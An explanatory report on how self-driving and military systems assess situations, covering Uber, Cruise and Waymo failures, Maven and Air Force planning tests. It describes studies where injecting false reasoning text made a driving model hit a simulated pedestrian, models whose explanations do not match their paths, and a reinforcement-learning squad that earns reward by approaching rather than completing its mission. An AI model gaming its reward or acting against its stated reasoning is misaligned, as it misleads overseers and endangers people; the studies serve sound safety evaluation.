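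The reasoning improved driving in some tests. A model that wrote explanations left the road in 11 percent of 75 difficult simulated scenes, compared with 17 percent for a model that produced only a path. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, but that is well within the margin of error. The other road users followed recorded paths and did not react to the car, so the simulation could not test how the model handles an officer who responds when the car hesitates. NVIDIA then drove a test car with the model through city streets without human intervention.

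The current version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and accepts input from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA intends it mainly as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of its six predicted paths was off by 0.911 metres on average, barely better than the 0.916 metres of the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. On NVIDIA's own test of driving reasoning, it scored 0.433, against 0.414 for the smaller model and 0.502 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5. The general model's lead supports the case for using broad knowledge in rare scenes, though a high reasoning score does not show that a model can steer a car.

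Alpamayo 2 Super can also summarise its plan as a "meta-action", such as yield, stop or change lanes. Engineers could pass the meta-action to a conventional planner, or check it against the path. At the junction, it would be an obvious warning if the meta-action were "stop" but the path crossed the stop line.

### Does the stated reasoning drive the car?

A single large network lacks inspectable steps, and adding a written explanation may not supply them. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some designs produce the explanation and the car's planned path from the same image features, without making the path depend on the explanation. The two can then agree even if the explanation has no influence on the path. To test for that influence, researchers replace the explanation, keep everything else the same and measure how far the path moves.

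*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator to test whether driving models act on their stated reasoning. The speed of one research model, ORION, usually matched its reasoning. Inserting a different explanation made ORION plan to drive more slowly, but shuffling the words of that explanation had practically the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. ORION's path therefore depended on patterns in the text rather than its meaning. Another model, Alpamayo 1.5, did respond to meaning, since inserting text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds on an empty road.

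That influence is dangerous if the text is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues placed a simulated pedestrian near the kerb and repeatedly inserted the statement that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the centre. The false statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The model always stopped when it used its own reasoning. The text seems to matter most when the visual evidence is faint, as it may be for an officer's hand, which occupies only a small part of the image. The model probably relied more on text than it would on a real road, because the simulator's images differ from the real footage NVIDIA trained it on.

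Tests on real footage show a weaker influence. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared changes to the meaning of a model's reasoning text with harmless rewording. Changing the decision in the text moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than rewording did, about a fifth of the change caused by blanking the cameras. For ORION and another model, AutoVLA, changing the meaning had, on average, only about 3 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about five times as much effect as changing its meaning.

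Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the car went in the direction its explanation stated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, although the meaning of its text had little influence. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, about as often as a coin toss would. Some of those mismatches may be small movements to one side on a road that bends the other way, because the test used only the path's endpoint. Even so, someone reading "nudge left" could not rely on the car to go left. Whether a car's path matches its explanation is therefore a separate question from whether the explanation influences the path.

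Chembu and colleagues found no correlation across ten driving models between answering questions about a scene correctly and planning an accurate path when the scene changed. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but correct answers are still weak evidence that a model will plan a good path.

Training can bring a model's explanation and its path closer together. When NVIDIA rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 only for good explanations, their quality rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 0.85. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) also rewards a driving model for reasoning that matches its actions, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to check the match while the car is driving. This check could stop a car whose explanation is "wait for the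 officer" but whose path enters the junction. It would not help if the model misclassified a wave meant for the next lane as one meant for its own, because the explanation and the path would then agree.

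## Why do self-driving cars misread scenes whose objects they have detected?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, and the car tracked her until the impact. The crash is one of the best-documented failures of situational assessment because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct how the software classified her at each moment.

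### Tempe: a person with no predicted path

The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
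| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and its past positions. It used the label to assign the object a goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded before the change.

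The woman was walking across the road, but until the last second and a half the software predicted only that she would stand still or travel up the road in the next lane. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her movement that could have corrected this prediction. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, she would have moved 4.5 metres in the three seconds between the first detection and the first "bicycle" label, which is more than the width of a lane and far more than a lidar's measurement error. Projecting her recent motion forward, without any label, would probably have put her in the car's lane.

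Even the right label might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk, and it could predict their path from their speed only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The design did not consider jaywalkers, according to the NTSB. This resembles using a base rate of zero in Bayes' theorem for crossing away from a crosswalk, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The lack of a crosswalk is useful context because it makes crossing less likely, but the engineers in effect treated a traffic rule as a description of how people behave.

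A woman pushing a bicycle also fits poorly into a scheme where the software must choose between "pedestrian" and "bicycle". Software that kept several possible labels, each with a probability, could have continued to use her past positions while the correct label was uncertain.

The car could still have stopped if the software had recognised the danger 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first labelled her a bicycle. At 45 mph, a car braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² needs 1.44 seconds of warning if full braking begins at once. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It would have covered 26 metres in that time and about 16 more before stopping, a total of 42 metres, which corresponds to 2.1 seconds of warning. The recorded speeds put the car roughly 50 metres from the point of impact at 2.6 seconds, leaving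 about 0.4 seconds to spare. At 1.2 seconds it was only 22 metres away and would have needed 26 to stop, even with immediate full braking.

When the software finally recognised the danger, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had designed it to do this whenever avoiding a collision required more than the braking limits allowed, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The rule did not account for how much time was left before a collision, and the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during that second.

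After the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, so the design ruled out hard braking when a crash was certain. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. By the same formula, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced that to about 17 mph. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little.

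Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. When Uber ran the revised software on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information. It is weaker evidence that the new software would handle other unusual scenes, since Uber's engineers knew about this one when they revised the software. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

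Before Uber's self-driving test car hit a pedestrian, its radar and lidar detected her, but its software took 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. This finding, from the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contradicts a 2019 editorial by Lawless and colleagues, who relied on the preliminary report and concluded that the machine had worked. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for not managing the risk that its software could not classify the pedestrian or predict her path. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

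### Cruise: the wrong kind of collision

The Tempe software recognised the danger too late for the car to stop, whereas a driverless car in San Francisco made its worst mistake after it had stopped. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car began to brake but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then drove about 20 feet towards the side of the road, dragging her and reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

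Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and engineers at the consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. The investigators reported in January 2024 that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible default after a side impact, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The software had also briefly detected the woman's legs in images from a side camera, but did not classify or track them.

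The car had registered that it had hit something but misjudged the kind of collision. A side impact usually means that another vehicle has bumped into the car and nobody is underneath, so the car can move. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it must stay still. Both collisions produce a jolt, so to tell them apart the car had to use context, in this case the person who had been in front of it a moment before.

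The threshold from the earlier discussion of when to act suggests a simple safeguard. If driving with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should pull over only if the chance that someone is there is below about 0.1 percent. A car that has just braked for something directly in front of it and then lost track of it cannot put the chance that low, so it should stay stopped.

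The car also had no need to hurry. It had already stopped, so a remote worker could have spent a minute looking at the camera images. Another driver may run into a car that blocks a lane for that minute, but hazard lights reduce the risk. The car needed a better assessment or lower confidence in the one it had, and faster computing would have provided neither. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

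### Waymo: lanes that are empty because they are closed

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco were single events, but in 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly misread the same kind of scene, even after the company changed its procedures and software.

| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed freeways or lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six incidents in Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had changed its procedures |
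| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area | A halt to freeway driving and a recall of 3,871 cars |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents | |
| November 9 | Three incidents | California's freeway ban, a nationwide pause and a recall of 4,488 cars |

According to Waymo's June recall filing with NHTSA, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had planned. A list of planned closures could in principle have kept the cars away, and Waymo took a similar approach in its first remedy, changing its operations to give the cars better information about freeway closures. A month later, the cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones.

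Waymo's explanation for the Bay Area entries covers two different failures. A car may not recognise a construction zone, or it may recognise the zone but treat it as less important than a nearby truck. More training images of cones might help with the first failure but would do little for the second. The filing does not specify how many of the seven cars made each mistake.

Software designed to avoid other vehicles may also favour an empty lane. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, suggests that the cars may have used the closed road to get around backed-up traffic. A queue contains many objects that a car could hit, while a closed lane may contain none for several hundred metres, so software that counts only detected objects will rate the closed lane as safer. The lane is empty because a road crew has reserved it for workers and their machines, and that context makes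 it dangerous.

Riding in such a car could be frightening. One passenger wrote on social media that the car had "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). This is one passenger's account, but the recall filing confirms that cars running the software could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed.

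The June update addressed both failures. It improved how the software recognizes construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Slowing down is a sensible precaution, but it helps only if the software detects signs of a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

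The cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and to Bay Area freeways about a month later. From October 1, they entered closed lanes at least 11 more times, according to the new recall documents (reported by Rivers, 2026, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The three cars that entered a closure on US 101 on November 5 were presumably among the first eight.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department announced the ban six days later, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo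 then stopped its freeway rides in all its other markets as well. Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once before in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. The recall for closed lanes still had no permanent remedy on November 30. For now, Waymo keeps the cars off freeways. This works by narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are allowed to drive, without improving the cars' situational assessment.

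Koopman, a safety researcher, had criticised this pattern in June, before the later entries. He pointed out that Waymo had also tried quick fixes for cars that drove into floodwater or passed stopped school buses, and further incidents had followed in both cases. In his view, restrictions on where the cars may drive are hard to maintain because hazards that nobody has listed keep appearing. He also asked whether learned driving models make such errors harder to correct.

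The November entries strengthen his criticism because they happened after a full recall with new software, but they do not settle the question about learned models. A wrong rule is easier to find and correct than a gap in a network's training, yet the engineers of the Tempe software, which relied on explicit labels and rules, still overlooked jaywalkers.

A car can even detect a possible hazard correctly and still respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an incident on April 20, 2026, in which an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected that the flooded lane ahead might be impassable. The car slowed down but did not stop, although a car that still cannot judge the water's depth has to stop before reaching it.

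### Instructions that remain in force

In a traffic break, one or more police cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway, so that no one can pass and the road ahead empties. Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past one, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Drivers need to recognise the weaving as an instruction to stay back, because a car that swerves from lane to lane would otherwise look like an erratic vehicle that a cautious driver might want to leave behind.

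Waymo's second November recall concerns junctions where people direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car at first obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, two weeks before it announced the recall.

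An officer's instruction to stop still applies when a bus drives between the officer and the car. If the software decides again in every frame whether an officer is giving a signal, it cannot distinguish losing sight of the officer from the end of the instruction, and it goes back to following the traffic light. Waymo has not published enough detail to show that this is what happened. One remedy would be to store the instruction and keep it in force until the officer gives another signal or clearly leaves. The software would also need a limit on how long to wait, because a car that failed to detect the officer leaving could otherwise stay at the junction long afterwards.

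The school bus errors are similar. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus, and stay stopped, while its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended. Waymo's cars stopped, or began to, and then drove on while the signals were still active, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its software to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, according to the same filing. That is useful when a fire engine needs to pass, but it may have conflicted with the instruction to remain stopped.

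The school district in Austin, Texas, alone documented 19 such incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo reported that the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal.

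### Why the crash rate can still be low

Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95 percent, a figure that Rivers quotes.

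Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo set out the method in a 2025 paper on the company's first 56.7 million miles. They counted every crash of a given severity that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault, and divided by the miles driven. They compared this rate with the human rate in police records from the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because many people never report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo must report its own.

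Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage. NHTSA has estimated that about a third of human crashes with injuries go unreported. Without a correction of that size, Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 percent. The study by Teoh and colleagues, who do not work for Waymo, also found far fewer rear-end collisions.

The comparison has other limits. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver in some scenes. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have about three over the distance Waymo has analysed, too few for a reliable comparison of deaths. The analysis also ended in June, before the autumn entries into closed lanes.

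Those entries would hardly have changed the crash statistics, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. But 11 entries without a collision are weak evidence that such entries are harmless. If each entry independently had a 20 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9 percent chance that none of the 11 did.

Even errors that do cause crashes can disappear in an average if the scene is rare. Suppose that human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles, and a driverless car has 0.5 in ordinary traffic. In one mile out of every 10,000, however, the car meets a kind of scene that it misreads, and there it has 1,000 injury crashes per million miles. Its overall rate is

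0.9999 × 0.5 + 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 0.6

crashes per million miles. The car is 80 percent safer than human drivers on average, although it is more than 300 times as dangerous in the rare scene as a human is on an average mile. A passenger who wants to know whether to take a robotaxi across town should look at the average. A road worker standing behind the cones has more reason to care about the rare scene.

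People drive into closed lanes too, so a full comparison for that worker would need the number of closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly and the rate at which human drivers enter similar ones. The June recall filing contains neither, so the cars may enter closed lanes no more often than people do.

A fleet's errors would still cluster more than human drivers' errors, because its cars all run much the same software. Suppose ten vehicles approach each of 100 closures. If each human driver has a 1 percent chance of misreading a closure, about ten drivers will enter a closure, mostly at different places. If the fleet's software misreads one closure in 100, ten cars will also enter a closure, but all at the same place. The seven entries on May 18 look more like the second pattern. A road crew can put the cones back after one driver's mistake, but it has much less time to do so if the next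 car makes the same mistake a minute later.

Shared software also allows a single update to correct every car. Waymo installed the June remedy on its whole driverless fleet in two weeks, far faster than anyone could retrain several thousand human drivers. But an update that misses some closures leaves every car with the same gap. Waymo could look for such gaps by testing new software on recorded closures of many designs, and by reporting how often its cars enter the closures they encounter, as well as crashes per mile.

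## How fast and how accurate are military assessment systems?

Most public figures on military assessment systems measure how fast they work or how many targets they handle. Armed forces seldom publish their software's wrong assessments. Waymo, by contrast, has to report its cars' crashes, which is partly why outsiders can check its safety record.

### What Maven does

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting, which the company Palantir builds. It is a decision support system, meaning that it assesses and recommends while a person formally decides. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. By 2024, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

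Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. Maven shows these detections on a single map, together with information from radar signals, electronic communications and other sources. The map outlines friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg reporting. When a user selects a target, Maven uses distance, fuel and time to strike to compare the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it. It can also propose a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. After the attack, it can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

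Since late 2024, Maven has also used a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. A former technology chief for Maven, cited by CSIS, says these models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. These tasks belong to levels 2 and 3 of data fusion, which makes them situational assessment in the full sense. Neither CSIS nor Klare reports how often the model does them correctly. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a dispute over its terms of use, and a different model would need new tests.

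Much of Maven's speed comes from automating data collection. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, recalls that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If those rough figures are right, software that did all the gathering would make an analyst about 33 times as fast without improving the analysis.

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in 2020, soldiers found an inflatable tank in satellite images and sent its position to a Marine missile unit, which took more than 12 hours. The same step now takes less than a minute, according to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. The inflatable stood in for a real tank in the exercise, but in a war it would be a decoy, and sending its position faster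 would not prevent the unit from wasting a missile on it.

In later exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. But the assessment compares an exercise with a war, and the quoted passage does not give either cell's error rate. The corps was also helping to develop the software it was testing, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*.

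According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. An official quoted in Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project puts the capacity at 5,000 a day. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and how many targets planners had prepared before the war, so it is a poor measure of how fast the software makes assessments. It does not measure accuracy either, because it would include strikes on the wrong buildings.

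### Automatic defences

Ship and missile defences assess a much narrower situation. Their computers track approaching objects, identify those that behave like threats and rank them by urgency. A simple method ranks them by time to arrival, which is distance divided by closing speed. A missile 12 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres per second arrives in 48 seconds. One 30 kilometres away and closing at 1,000 metres per second arrives in 30 seconds, so the computer should deal with it first.

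The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided gun, and the Army's Patriot missile system can both engage targets without further human action once a crew has activated them and authorized them to do so. Neither uses AI in the modern sense, according to a Hoover Institution essay. Their traditional software gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test than a learned model. It can still make catastrophic mistakes, as noted in the essay, because an object that is not a missile may fit the software's rule for identifying one.

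Even this narrow assessment remains unsolved. In September 2026 the Pentagon invited companies to propose AI software for identifying space and missile threats, because existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep threat models current. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software should update its picture fast enough to guide operational decisions. Closely spaced objects pose the same problem as two aircraft inside one gate. The problem also arises when a warhead flies among decoys and pieces of its own rocket at several kilometres per second.

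### How well does Maven recognise objects?

The published accuracy figures for Maven are mostly old and concern the recognition of single objects. When US forces first used its algorithms in Somalia in 2017, the software labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on the same book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Yet Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy one week into the first combat trials.

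Both figures could be true. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software detects 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and shadows as vehicles. It finds 80 percent of the vehicles, but 56 percent of its detections are wrong. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also report false detections.

In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 6 percent of the objects. In practice, they would probably miss many of the same camouflaged vehicles. Still, software sometimes detects what people overlook. During one early raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot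 a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike, and Maven found him in the same video in less than a second.

Accuracy also depended on the surroundings. Models that were right 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan were right only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. This problem, called distribution shift, also affects driving software in fog. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. Maven's developers had more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021–22 but kept only about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Training a replacement could require 10,000 labelled images, which are hard to collect quickly when a war begins somewhere new.

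*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre long after its introduction in Ukraine. As calculated earlier, a truck-mounted missile launcher that drives off at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of 79 square kilometres after five minutes. With ten wrong detections per square kilometre, a search of that area would produce about 790 wrong detections and at most one correct one. The reported figure presumably covers every kind of object, so a search for launchers alone would produce fewer errors, but analysts would still need other evidence to find the truck in time.

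CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no recognition rate. Image recognition has advanced greatly, so the 60 percent figure probably understates what Maven can do now. The drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines is a more lasting concern, because even a better model can fail in surroundings its training data did not cover.

### The Air Force experiments

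The US Air Force has published more about how well software makes plans. Since April 2025 it has held a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, several companies and a military team build tools for part of the work of battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force held a larger version, called MASH, in May 2026.

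| Experiment | Task | People alone | With software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Recommend possible actions against a target | Not published | Seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to identified targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | On a par with people, but some plans unworkable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% viable for people, 97% for the best tool |
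| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | Not published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate courses of action | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The Air Force Research Laboratory's account of DASH-1, *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), quotes the officer in charge as saying that machine support can dramatically reduce decision time. The seven-fold figure appears in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which also calculates that the software in DASH-2 produced 400 times as many plans per minute as people did. A commander who needs only one good plan should care more about the wait, which was 120 times shorter, and about whether the plan works.

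Some of the DASH-2 plans were wrong. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives an example from Major General Robert Claude, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor because it didn't account for the cloudy sky. Claude blamed the two-week development time, which was too short to build in all the checks, and expected later versions to do better.

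The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable and describes the software as about as accurate as people. This does not contradict Claude if people also produced unworkable plans, but the article does not give people's error rate. It does report that 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 percent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions are valid, someone still has to find the 1,800 that are not.

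### What "97 percent viable" means

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, on the most striking result, which came from DASH-3. The best tool from seven teams scored 97 percent on its plans, while people scored 48 percent, which appears to describe their plans in general. Choosing the best performer afterwards makes a result look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans and had an 85 percent chance of getting each one right, luck alone would raise the best score to about 93 percent on average. Luck could not explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent, but it could explain part of the winner's lead over the other tools, whose scores the Air Force did not publish.

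"Viable" presumably means that a force could carry out the plan, not necessarily that the plan would defeat the enemy or was better than the alternatives. The Air Force judged the plans itself. Neither Henley's article nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports the criteria, the number of plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

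Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the people also worked under unusual handicaps. The organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal, and put them under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They could not use the classified networks and data they were used to. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered some of it, but that the computer does not forget.

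Software would have this advantage in a real operation too, so the comparison is not entirely unfair. But the winning company had also prepared the briefing for its software beforehand, by standardising the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages into a form the software could use. The 97 percent therefore depended partly on human work that is not counted in the planning time of under a minute. In a war, new reports would keep arriving, and people or software would have to prepare those too.

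A low rate of viable plans also matters less if a team offers several. If three independent plans each have a 48 percent chance of being viable, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one is, although the commander still has to recognise which. Ten plans from one program are not fully independent, because all ten may rely on the same error, such as a table that overstates a missile's range.

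The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand, and the software did not have to deal with weather directly. The software also covered only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's process for preparing an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The most realistic picture of the software's use may come from one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point.

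The later experiments resembled real work more closely but produced less evidence of accuracy. In MASH, an "orchestrator" program connected tools from different companies, so that one tool's output became the next one's input. This is a harder test because errors can accumulate.

The claim that a crew completed five or six tasks in the time of one comes from a captain who took part, quoted in Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. The captain was comparing the crew's work with its own a week earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. The developers also sat behind the crews and changed the software based on their comments, which helps to improve a tool but makes its performance harder to measure. Ohlund later gave DefenseScoop only "initial trends", as analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

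Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes tools that recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action in the July 2026 experiment. The rules of engagement changed while the crews were working through the scenario. The article gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

### A squad's plan in six hours

Planning software can be slow. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, meant to help the leader of a small unit plan an attack. Corbett allows it six hours because small units often have only a few hours to plan. It runs on a single computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, which a unit could plausibly have with it.

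AGAMOTTO takes the positions of a friendly and an enemy squad, about ten soldiers each, from the Army's mapping software and recreates them in a simulated village. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives points for good results and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Unlike the DASH tools, which could work out answers from the tables in their briefing, AGAMOTTO has to learn each new mission by fighting it many times, so the simulation runs at 50 times normal speed.

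Corbett tested five versions of the training. All finished within the limit, in 2.6 to 3.8 hours, but none learned to destroy the enemy squad with acceptable losses. Four killed no enemies in an average attempt. The fifth killed one and lost half a soldier on average.

Corbett attributes the result to the software settling too early on a mediocre approach. The scoring may explain why, because a squad can score well without carrying out the mission. Destroying a ten-soldier squad earns 9.5 points (5 for the squad and 0.45 for each soldier) and ends the attempt. Each decision that brings the friendly squad closer to the enemy earns 0.002 points, and an attempt can last 5,000 steps, so a squad that makes a decision at every step can earn up to 10 points just by approaching. The standard version averaged 7.75 points without killing anyone, so it presumably earned them by moving.

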